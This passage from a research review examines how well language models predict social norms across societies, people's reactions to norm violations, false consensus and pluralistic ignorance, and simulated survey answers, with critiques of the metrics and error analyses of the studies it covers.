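Stretching the predictions to the right spread would make them worse. In a scenario with exactly GPT-5's average values, a spread 49% of the measured one and a correlation of 0.27, and with no error in the overall level, the squared error of GPT-5's predictions is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.49 × 0.27, or about 0.98, relative to giving every society the same average rating. Naming the society therefore improves the prediction by 2%. If the predictions were stretched to the full measured spread, the squared error would rise to 1 + 1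 − 2 × 0.27, or 1.46. The predicted differences are smaller than the real ones, but they are still too large given how weakly they correlate with which societies are actually stricter. Both problems affect any estimate of gaps between groups that relies on such predictions.

The samples used for the human benchmark were not representative, and about 70% of respondents in the average society were students. When the researchers told GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings, its average correlation with the students' actual ratings was 0.30. The general prompt had reached 0.28. The averages for students alone were also nearly the same as those for all respondents, so the high share of students is unlikely to explain the models' errors. Other features of the samples might explain them, since recruitment varied from place to place. On questions also included in representative surveys, such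 as belief in God, differences between the societies matched those surveys fairly well.

### Why one society's average is easier to predict

A model can do well within every society by predicting only what societies have in common. Suppose that people in society A rate laughing at a party 2.0, talking on a bus 1.0 and arguing at a funeral −2.0. People in society B rate them 1.6, 1.3 and −1.8. A model that predicts 1.8, 1.15 and −1.9 for both is never off by more than 0.2 points, and its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the ratings in each society. But it predicts no difference between A and B, even though B is stricter about laughing at parties and more relaxed about talking on buses.

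Real models vary their answers only slightly by society. When the researchers left out the society's name, a model's answers were on average 0.19 to 0.30 points from its mean answers across all 90 societies. Its answers for a named society were about as close to that mean, at 0.19 to 0.23 points.

The way models learn may favour the norms that societies share. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the idea that a model is a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because its training text combines the writing of many people. On this view, the more often people endorse a statement in the text, the more likely a model is to accept it. This would help a model predict widely shared norms, but it would help much less with the differences between two societies, particularly if few people have written about how acceptable singing on a bus is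 in each.

The models understated the differences between societies but exaggerated the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour within a society. Within a society, their ratings were spread 33 to 58% more widely across scenarios than people's were, so a general preference for moderate numbers doesn't explain the compression between societies. The models may lack information about particular societies, or they may have it and the prompt fails to bring it out, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

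It also lacks a simple baseline that predicts each of a society's ratings from the average across the other 89 societies. The researchers calculated how far each society is from that average, after removing differences in overall level, but they used this distance to explain the models' errors and did not test the average as a competing prediction. The within-society correlation of 0.86 is harder to interpret without the baseline's score.

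### Where the models did better

#### Kissing and flirting

GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations ranked the behaviours in much the same order. The survey asked some participants what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often they chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models predicted which societies objected to the behaviour.

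The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much societies differ, so it wasn't simply because societies differ more about kissing. They first found the link with GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the three other models. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides do warn tourists about kissing in public, and few mention newspapers. But the survey covered only 15 behaviours, so the pattern depends heavily on a handful of them.

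#### Local languages

The main prompts were in English, although participants had answered in local languages. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers also prompted the models in the language of the survey. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The predicted differences, whose spread had been too small, also grew, making up 22 to 69% of the shortfall.

A model can predict larger differences between societies without predicting them more accurately. In a separate test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 in each society's language instead of English raised the spread of its predictions across societies from 41% to 80% of the measured spread. But for each point by which a society differed from the others, Claude's predictions moved 0.41 points in the right direction, compared with 0.40 in English. Nearly all of the added variation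 was unrelated to the real differences. A prompt in Turkish may change how a model uses the rating scale, regardless of what information it has about Turkey.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

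#### Richer societies

The models made smaller errors for more developed societies, much as their predictions about climate action were better for richer countries. The correlation between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was between −0.52 and −0.77. Research on moral values in 63 countries, reported by PsyPost, also found large errors for non-Western populations.

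Models may predict norms better in more developed societies because of the pattern of ratings there, rather than because less text is available about poorer societies, which is the usual explanation. Ratings in more developed societies tended to be closer to the world average and to differ more sharply between scenarios. Both features make ratings easier to predict for a model that gives similar answers for every society, with strong contrasts between scenarios. Adjusting for these features removed most of the link between development and accuracy, and left no clear link for GPT-5.4 and Claude. However, development and sharp contrasts are so closely correlated that the data can't fully separate their effects.

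When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. But the actual survey answers from 3 to 23 other societies, depending on the model, matched these default answers better than Americans' survey answers did.

#### Changes over time

Most of the models also failed to estimate how norms had changed. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, had asked about 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies. The researchers asked each model to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with the measured change. Predicting that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right about the direction of change for 56% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 was right for 46%, Claude for 50%, GPT-5 for 52% and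 Gemini for 65%. Part of the measured change could come from differences between the two surveys' samples.

### How people react when someone breaks a norm

A norm also involves expectations about what happens to people who break it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call these expectations metanorms. They built a dataset, NormReact, to test whether language models reproduce them. It contains 450 norm violations based on situations from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear. Each of 871 American raters judged three violations.

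For each violation, raters said what three groups of observers would and should do: family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, and strangers. The options included doing nothing, praising, celebrating, gossiping, avoiding or confronting the violator, and informing an authority. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same survey.

People expected restraint, especially from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22% of their answers for family and close friends, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same three groups. The models predicted too much punishment overall, and their answers matched people's answers less well the more distant the observers were. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. Still, four of the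 six models adjusted for social distance, shifting towards doing nothing when the observers were strangers.

The models also predicted harsher emotions than people did. People sometimes expected the violator's family and close friends to feel shame or guilt, as a parent might after a child misbehaves. These emotions made up about 19% of people's answers for this group, but only about 4 to 11% of the models' answers.

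#### Why the scores for strangers are hard to interpret

Rai and colleagues scored the predictions of punishment with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of predicted punishments that are correct with the share of actual punishments that the model predicted. Here, "actual" refers to the raters' answers, not to observed behaviour. For what observers would do, the average F1 was only 0.48 for strangers. The paper gives two different sets of averages for the closer groups (0.80 and 0.70 in one passage, 0.69 and 0.56 in another), but the scores fall with distance in both.

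F1 falls when punishment becomes rarer, even if a model is no less skilful. The human answers imply that the share of violations observers punish is at most 78% for family and close friends and at most 40% for strangers. At those rates, a rule that always predicts punishment would score 0.88 and 0.57 respectively. Some of the decline in the models' scores therefore comes from the measure itself. The finding that models predict too much punishment doesn't depend on F1, because it also appears in the plain percentages.

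The same problem affects the comparison between the two questions. Average scores were lower for what observers should do than for what they would do, at 0.62 against 0.69 for family and close friends and 0.46 against 0.56 for coworkers and acquaintances. But people expected observers to gossip and thought they shouldn't, so the "should" answers probably contained less punishment, which alone would lower F1. The models' answers also shifted in the wrong direction when the question changed from "would" to "should", from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people continued to favour restraint.

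#### Whether either question measures a second-order belief

Rai and colleagues argue that "should" is harder because it requires a second-order belief about what others think ought to happen. In Bicchieri's terms, however, someone who says what a stranger should do is stating a personal normative belief. They would be stating a second-order belief only if asked what most people think a stranger should do. A rater could believe that strangers ought to step in and also believe that hardly anyone agrees.

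The "would" question comes closer because it asks for a guess about other people, but the guess is about their behaviour, so it is an empirical expectation. Raters may also guess wrong. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If the raters did so, the models are exaggerating estimates that were already too high. Someone who asked such a model how friends would react to a mistake could then expect even more anger than before.

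The models were not told to predict anyone's answers or to play a particular person. Their "would" answers are therefore their own estimates of behaviour, and their "should" answers are closer to advice. A model that recommends confronting a coworker who takes credit for other people's work may disagree with the raters and still be able to predict their answers. To test this, researchers would have to ask it what share of Americans would recommend confrontation.

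Besides rating how appropriate each behaviour is, some participants in the 90-society survey rated how common it is, which is an empirical expectation. Each scenario received about 377 of these commonness ratings worldwide, or roughly four per society. These existing ratings are enough to test whether models can predict what people in general believe others do, but far too few to compare societies.

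## Experiments on models' own estimates of agreement

Researchers mostly use models to forecast what people will answer. In a smaller group of experiments, they give the model an opinion or let it form one, ask it how many others share that opinion, and check whether its errors resemble human ones.

### The false consensus effect in four models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) gave four models the stories that Ross and colleagues had used with Stanford students. Besides the term paper and the supermarket commercial, these include one about a driver who can pay or contest a speeding ticket full of mistakes, and one about a referendum on funding space exploration. Each prompt described the model as an undergraduate with a certain name, gender and nationality. Half of the 40 characters were Korean and half were American, with equal numbers of men and women.

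When the models could choose freely, each model's characters almost always made the same choice. GPT-4 signed the supermarket's release for all 40 characters, and Claude 3 Opus refused for all 40. Measuring the false consensus effect requires comparing people who chose differently, so these answers left almost nothing to compare. The researchers therefore wrote a choice into the conversation as if the model had made it, once for each option, and then asked the model what percentage of its peers would choose each option.

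Choi and colleagues also tried to exclude other biases. An earlier study of medical questions had told models that most of their colleagues believed a certain answer, which could make a model conform to others' views rather than project its own. Choi and colleagues did not tell the models what other people believed, and they did not ask for reasoning.

The table shows how many points higher a model's estimate for an option was when it had "chosen" that option. The last column averages each model's two supermarket estimates, weighted to match the Stanford sample, where 66% would sign.

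| | Term paper | Supermarket | Speeding ticket | Space programme | Implied average guess, supermarket (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 63 |

The effect averaged about 11 points in the models and 19 among the students. It also varied much more from story to story in the models. Mixtral's ranged from 1 to 40 points, while the students' was nearly the same size in every story.

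Twelve of the 16 differences were statistically significant, but that means little because the researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and the characters differed only in name, gender and nationality. Claude answered 60% for all 40 characters who had "chosen" individual papers and 40% for all 40 who had "chosen" teams. A significance test wrongly treats these identical answers as coming from 40 independent participants, and with so little variation, even GPT-4's difference of 2.5 points on the speeding ticket counts as highly significant.

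Llama 2's answers on the supermarket story show why the false consensus effect and the average guess need separate tests. Llama 2 showed hardly any effect, since it gave almost the same estimate whichever option it had "chosen", yet its estimates imply an average guess within a point of the students'. Claude's effect was closer to the human size, but its average guess was 17 points too low.

The characters' nationality had some influence. In the 2019 comparison of Korean and American students, the effect on the supermarket story was 39 points among Koreans and 9 among Americans. The effect was also larger for GPT-4's Korean characters than for its American ones (15.5 points versus 1), and the same was true of Claude's (31 versus 20). But these gaps were less than half the size of the gap between the human students, and Llama 2 and Mixtral showed almost no gap. Gender made a significant difference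 in only two of 16 tests.

In their second study, Choi and colleagues added a passage of reasoning before asking for the estimate. When the passage argued for the option the model had not "chosen", the effect on the supermarket story reversed in all four models, and Claude's went from 25.5 points to −29.5. An irrelevant passage raised Llama 2's effect from 1 point to 37. Instructions to reason step by step and then reconsider reduced Claude's effect on this story to about 2 points but raised GPT-4's from 8 to 24.5. Choi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect, which is true of some models and stories.

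The effect is much harder to change in people. Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting onto others after a warning and repeated feedback. The models' estimates seem to have followed whichever option the preceding text favoured, including the short text that assigned them a choice.

All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the exact figures say little about current ones.

### What a model could project

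Dawes argued that projection is reasonable because a person's own choice is a sample of one from the group. A model is not a Stanford student, and a choice that researchers typed into the conversation contains no information about students. If the model is asked for its own best estimate, the effect should therefore be zero, and the average of 11 points is too large. If it is asked to answer as a student who made that choice, the effect should match the human effect of about 19 points, and 11 is too small.

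Choi and colleagues take the first view and look for prompts that minimise the effect. A researcher who wants to simulate a population should take the second view, and some of Choi and colleagues' remedies would make the model worse at this. The prompts leave the task ambiguous because they describe a character but then ask "you" for an estimate.

Letting models choose their own answers avoids the problem of an assigned view, but those answers may not be independent of their estimates of what others think. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time. The models may be projecting to an extreme degree, assuming that everyone thinks as they do, or their "own" answers may already summarize what people tend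 to write. Both explanations predict that the two answers will usually match, so the match can't show which is right.

The cases where a model's own answer differs from the answer it predicts most people would give are more informative. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly expected most people to agree. A model can therefore distinguish its own view from most people's, at least for sayings, which accounted for most of the differences.

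### Agents that hide their opinions

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* tested groups of 20 agents in 100 scenarios, each about a policy such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. In each group, 16 agents were instructed to oppose the policy privately and four to support it. The agents then discussed the policy for two rounds, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each.

Across eight models, between 64% (GPT-4o-mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents conformed in public. The study identified conformity by searching for words such as "oppose" and "concerns", and counted any statement without a clear lean as conforming. Human raters who checked 100 GPT-4o-mini scenarios found more conformity than the word search did (70% compared with 58%), even though the search method seems likely to exaggerate conformity.

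The agents' prompts encouraged conformity by describing other people as supportive and telling the agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Without these two lines, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, and the study concludes from this that conformity emerges from the interaction. But the prompts still named who had endorsed the policy and included endorsements designed to make dissent socially risky. In the leaf-blower scenario, for example, opponents could look anti-environment, according to the endorsement. The agents could therefore have been following a strong hint even without being told to fit in.

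An agent then openly voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. The study counted a cascade when the share of opponents speaking out rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios, at most 26% of any other model's, and none of Kimi's. In a further test with four models, GPT-4o's figure rose to 64% when the agent claimed to have spoken privately with several people who shared its concerns, and fell to 25% when the agent cited an anonymous poll in which 80% were opposed.

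The study concludes that simulations make norms look more stable than they are, because a single dissenter can overturn a human norm. It cites the fall of the Berlin Wall and #MeToo, but people remember these cases because the norm collapsed, and the study didn't have human groups discuss the same 100 scenarios. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) did compare simulated groups with the human groups they imitated, and the simulated groups ended with identical answers more often. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed high even if the agents couldn't see each other, so some of the consensus in such groups may come from using copies of one model rather than from social pressure.

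#### Are the low estimates errors of reasoning?

After the discussion, agents built on three of the models privately estimated what share of members opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi. Kimi's average is unreliable because the study also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi's estimates were below 50%, which is impossible if they averaged 42%.

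Both estimates are low, but they are higher than the discussion suggested. About 87% of GPT-4o's opponents conformed, so only about 10% of a typical group would have voiced opposition before the open dissenter spoke. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure is about 29%. An agent that believed what its colleagues said would have given estimates near these figures. The agents guessed that many members were hiding their opposition, as they themselves were, but did not raise their estimates enough. This is a reasonable inference, and perhaps even a good one, for an observer who knows only its own view and a misleading conversation.

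To show that the discussion caused the error, the study would need estimates made before the discussion and without the instruction that described others as supportive. To show that the error resembles a human one, it would also need estimates from people who had read the same transcripts.

#### When the private opinions are the model's own

In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), models formed their own opinions rather than being assigned them. Four copies of a model each decided privately whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review, in areas such as hiring and financial compliance. They then read scripted comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong option without stating a vote. Finally, each copy made a public decision and guessed what the others had privately decided.

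The comments made all nine models less accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77% correct to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 79% to 66%. The models were worse at guessing what the other agents had privately decided. The three Gemini models were wrong about the majority's decision 67% to 77% of the time, while picking one of the three options at random would be wrong about 67% of the time.

Projection would have helped here, because the Gemini models' private decisions were right about 78% of the time. Even if the copies' mistakes were unrelated, an agent that assumed the others had decided as it did would have been wrong less than a third of the time. These agents projected too little and trusted the comments too much. People tend to make the opposite mistake, as when Krueger and Clement's students gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's.

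Misjudging others did not always lead to conformity. Gemini 3.5 Flash attributed the hinted option to its colleagues in 66% of cases, but switched from a correct private decision to that option in only 11%. Mostly it judged the others to be wrong and kept its own answer. Measuring only public decisions would have missed most of these mistaken estimates.

Revealing the private decisions corrected 62% to 100% of the cases in which an agent had switched away from a right answer. The anonymous poll worked less well among GPT-4o agents, but the tasks differ. An agent whose task is to answer correctly can adopt its colleagues' mostly correct decisions, while an agent prompted to fit in may stay quiet even when shown that others agree with it.

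### Rerunning the campus drinking study

Other researchers have given simulated respondents the questionnaires from human studies to compare the size of simulated and human errors. In one of these studies, by Prentice and Miller (1993), students rated on 11-point scales how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. They rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves.

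Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran this study and 11 others with ten models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They tested four levels of detail about the participants: no description, a statement that they were human participants, demographic facts, or a life story. Real students placed the average student 1.71 points above themselves. The median gap among the simulations was in the same direction but only 0.63 points, little more than a third as large.

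Across the 12 studies, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. When the direction was right, 54% of effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, and exaggeration was more common than understatement. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every simulated effect by three, would therefore not work.

Adding demographic facts about the participants improved agreement only slightly on average, and adding life stories made almost no difference. On the campus study, DeepSeek V3.2's scores differed by up to 13 points out of 100 across three prompts that gave the same information in different words.

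The size of the effect in humans is uncertain. Liu and colleagues list a Cohen's *d* of 1.31 for the 1993 gap and values of 0.44, 0.70 and 1.04 from later studies of student drinking norms. These studies used different questions and samples, so the values aren't strictly comparable. Still, a simulation that produced a third of the 1993 effect would be far off for that campus but might be about right for another.

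#### A high score with little information about size

*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on the same campus study. Its method, SPIN, uses three prompts. In the first, the model infers traits, such as sensitivity to norms, from a participant's profile. In the second, it describes how someone with these traits would react to the situation, and in the third, it chooses an answer based on that reaction without seeing the profile. SPIN scored between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1 on the campus study and beat five simpler methods with each of four models.

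These scores look high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. To score a gap between two ratings, they divided the error by 10 and subtracted the result from 1. If simulated students saw no difference between themselves and others, the simulation would miss the main gap by 1.71 points and still score 0.83 on it. A simulation that produced a gap of the same size in the opposite direction would score 0.66.

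The overall score also covers much besides the gaps, such as average ratings and willingness to protest against a ban on beer kegs. A separate subscore, the study's closest measure of pluralistic ignorance, combines five gaps with two checks on whether respondents ranked themselves, their friends and the average student in the right order. SPIN had the best result on this subscore with only one of the four models.

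Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on this subscore, at 0.984, when given the plain questionnaire with no description of the participant. A score that high means an average error of at most about 0.2 points per gap, so the model reproduced the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. Deng and colleagues kept the human results out of the prompts, but the model may have learned the result from a well-known 1993 paper in its training data.

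### From the direction of an error to its size

The direction of these biases is easy to guess. A forecaster who always predicted projection would have been right about the direction on nearly all of Ross and colleagues' questionnaire items.

A model can also learn the direction of the error from text that describes it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that models' biases come partly from an extreme sensitivity to human behaviour documented in their training data. On this account, a model trained on text that describes people as loss-averse may act loss-averse whatever the consequences. A model could also make simulated students overestimate their classmates' comfort with drinking because psychology textbooks report that students do. That would be real knowledge about people, but textbooks seldom report how large the error is on a particular campus or whether it has shrunk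 since 1993.

Testing whether a model can predict the size of an error requires populations in which the size varies. The research on drinking at 130 American colleges and universities would work, because students overestimated others' drinking by much more at some colleges than at others. If a model's predicted errors were larger where the real ones were larger, and closer to them than a single fixed guess for every college, its predictions would reflect more than the textbook result that students overestimate their peers' drinking. Cases where the usual error reverses, such as the one Galesic and colleagues found for lacking money for food, would be another good test, because a model that has learned only that people project would get them wrong.

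A model might predict a human bias well even if it doesn't show that bias itself. GPT-4 gave almost the same estimate for the term-paper vote whichever option it had "chosen", but if asked, it might still have predicted that students who chose differently would guess differently. None of these experiments asked a model directly what human participants had guessed, as Powdthavee and Geiger did for climate action. Testing the same model both ways would show whether simulating respondents adds anything to a direct forecast.

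## Calibration failures in simulated surveys

When researchers have compared simulated respondents with direct forecasts of people's own opinions, the forecasts have usually come closer to the survey results. This matters for second-order beliefs because a predicted perception gap often combines an estimate of what a group thinks (p) with an estimate of what its members believe the group thinks (s), and an error in either estimate carries into the gap.

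### How models produce survey estimates

Simulated respondents became popular after Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave a language model the profiles of real American survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a collection of about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they read the probabilities of answers A, B and C directly, which is quicker than collecting answers. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then found that simulated samples vary less than real ones.

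A model can also state the whole distribution in its reply, for instance that 25% of a group chose A and 45% chose C. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with reading off the model's answer probabilities and with having it write 30 simulated answers in a row. Five models estimated how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country had answered. GPT-4's stated percentages put about 23% of the answers in the wrong option, compared with 28% for the simulated answers and 55% for the answer probabilities. The answer probabilities were less accurate than assuming that every option is equally popular, which gives an error of 36%.

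A simpler test shows that the model's probabilities can be wrong even when it has the right figure. The researchers told the model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for one flip. The probability it assigned to "heads" was often far from that figure, even though it could state the figure correctly or write a realistic series of flips. Some of the difference between the other two methods is due to chance, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be about 11.5% off on average.

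*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey and experimental data. A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming all options are equally popular scores 0. If 70% of people answer yes and a model predicts 58%, it has covered 8 of the 20 points between an even split and the truth, so it scores about 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but letting models reason for longer made almost no difference. Stronger models have come out since, so current models probably score higher.

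### Too little variety

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the participants and their twins. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' averaged only 0.20.

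The 500 answers added little accuracy. On a measure where random answers score 0.63 and perfect ones score 1, the twins scored 0.748. Simulated respondents with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The personal details did help rank people. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale and their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but each twin is a point off.

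The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues liken this to the error from surveying about 10 people, though a stricter calculation (1/0.352²) gives eight. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers did no better overall.

Part of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their chatbot versions. The extra training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on the questions that divide people most. For a yes-or-no question, it lowers scores when the split is more even than about 76 to 24. People worldwide split 69 to 31 on giving 1% of their income to fight climate change, so the extra training would probably lower scores on that question.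 People's guesses about others also vary widely, which suggests that chatbots will simulate those guesses badly too.

### Answers that fit together too well

Real people's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected. For example, someone's view on climate policy is a poor predictor of their view on health care for veterans. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three recent models answer American surveys as people with a given age, education, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those in the human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

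GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, was the furthest from the human data. Within each party, its answers varied 41% as much as people's did. It answered all of a respondent's questions at once, while the other two models answered them one at a time, which may have made its answers more uniform.

Older models show the same pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell had GPT-4o predict a person's view on one statement from their view on another. Across 2,016 pairs of statements, the model was good at identifying which opinions go together, but its correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. One likely reason is that the model always gave its single best guess, which hides the exceptions. The same thing probably happened with the GPT-4o agents that simulated partisans.

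Researchers often try to make simulated answers more varied by increasing randomness, telling the model to avoid stereotypes, or adding a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods mostly added noise. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With these methods, respondents simulated by Qwen3.8 switched in 15 to 18%, so a simulated survey would show changes of opinion that never happened.

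One method gives each simulated respondent lasting peculiarities. For example, a liberal Democrat might rarely follow politics and be somewhat more conservative on climate than most people with similar politics. The method then adjusts the answers to match known totals for each party. With Qwen3.8, this brought the correlation between unrelated issues down to 1.1 times the human level, and respondents switched sides in 7.4% of cases. The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling that model that people often hold mixed views, then making the same adjustment to party totals, gave more realistic correlations than the method did.

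Models' answers are also too consistent across different questions about the same issue. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys that had asked people whether they believed false claims and whether they would share them. Models including GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 then answered as those respondents, using profiles of their demographics, attitudes, habits and social contacts.

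| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Correlation, simulated | Variation in belief explained by the profile, people | Variation explained, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

The table probably overstates the problem, because the researchers averaged the answers of 13 model set-ups before calculating the simulated figures. Averaging removes random variation that remains in a single person's answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 7% and 83%.

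A person's own view and their guess about others' views are also two answers about the same issue. If a model links them as strongly as it links belief to sharing, it will exaggerate the false consensus effect.

### Wording and groups

Presenting the same information in a different format can change a model's results. In one variation, Choi, Young and Ferrara replaced respondents' individual answers in the profiles with summary scores. For willingness to share health claims, this more than doubled the distance between GPT-5.1's answers and people's, but cut the distance by more than half for another model, Olmo 3.1. Researchers therefore can't assume that a format that works for one model will work for another.

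Simulated respondents can also overreact to the content of a question. Bang and colleagues used an experiment in which people read news framed around a topic, such as crime or health care, before giving their views on public spending. The framing shifted people's views on the relevant topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but it shifted the views of Qwen3.8's ordinary simulated respondents by 0.64.

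Accuracy also differs between groups. When Hu and colleagues asked five models for the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population, the models' scores fell by 1 to 5 points on average. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5 for political groups and 1 for men and women. These drops are probably close to the worst case because the researchers chose questions on which groups differ most. In the digital-twin study, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes and for political moderates.

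Predicting what religious Americans think secular Americans believe could be even harder, because a model may answer with secular Americans' general reputation instead. Some simulated partisans seemed to make the same kind of error.

### The people a respondent knows

The profiles in the study of false claims described the people each respondent discussed such topics with. In the American health survey, they included the number of these contacts, their average age and political leaning, and how many of them knew each other. These details helped predict people's real answers. For the simulated answers, attitudes and habits were the main predictors, and removing the details about contacts from the statistical analysis made little or no difference. Averaging across models can't easily explain this, since it should make a real influence of social contacts easier to detect.

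The models' neglect of social contacts may come from their training text. Choi, Young and Ferrara examined about 42,600 passages of reasoning that models wrote before answering. The passages often mentioned trust in science or political leaning but seldom mentioned social contacts. Text from an open training collection often linked trust in science and social media use to misinformation. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it.

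Ignoring social contacts could cause larger errors in a study of second-order beliefs, because people partly judge the public by their friends, relatives and colleagues. Suppose two people of the same age and party both support a carbon tax. One works with other supporters, and the other lives in a town where nearly everyone opposes it. They may make very different guesses about national support. A model that relies on their attitudes would predict similar guesses for both, and would wrongly attribute the influence of their contacts to projection.

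The mistake would matter most for groups with unusual social circles, such as supporters of a policy in regions where it is unpopular. Campaigns may particularly want to reach these groups.

Models sometimes overstate how much others' opinions influence people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) simulated 341 people from an earlier experiment on immigration and energy. Each person had rated a statement, seen other participants' ratings, and been given a chance to change their own. The further others' ratings were from their own, the more people tended to change theirs, with a correlation of about 0.32. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher in 8 of them.

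The form of the information may explain the contrast. A profile summarizes a respondent's contacts in a few statistics among many other facts, while the experiment showed the models other people's opinions and then asked for a new answer. The studies also used different models, and those used by Proma and colleagues were older open ones. Neither study asked respondents to estimate public opinion. A useful test would keep a simulated person's own views fixed, change only their friends' opinions, and compare the resulting shift in the model's guesses about public opinion with how much real people's guesses vary with their friends' opinions.

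### What the errors do to a perception gap

Suppose that predictions of p and s are each typically 5 points off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The resulting error in the gap depends on the correlation between the two errors, *r*:

error in gap = √(error in p² + error in s² − 2*r* × error in p × error in s)

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the predicted gap is typically off by √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points. If they correlate at 0.8, the typical error is √(25 + 25 − 40), or 3.2 points, because the two predictions tend to be too high or too low together, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the shared error. The table shows the effect if errors follow bell curves and are independent between groups.

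| Correlation between the two errors | Typical error in the gap | Chance that a true gap of 10 points appears negative | Chance of misordering two groups whose gaps differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.7 | 12% | 21% |
| 0 | 7.1 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Two models that predict p and s equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict gaps. Estimating the correlation requires data from groups that have answered both questions, so testing a model on opinion polls alone won't reveal it.

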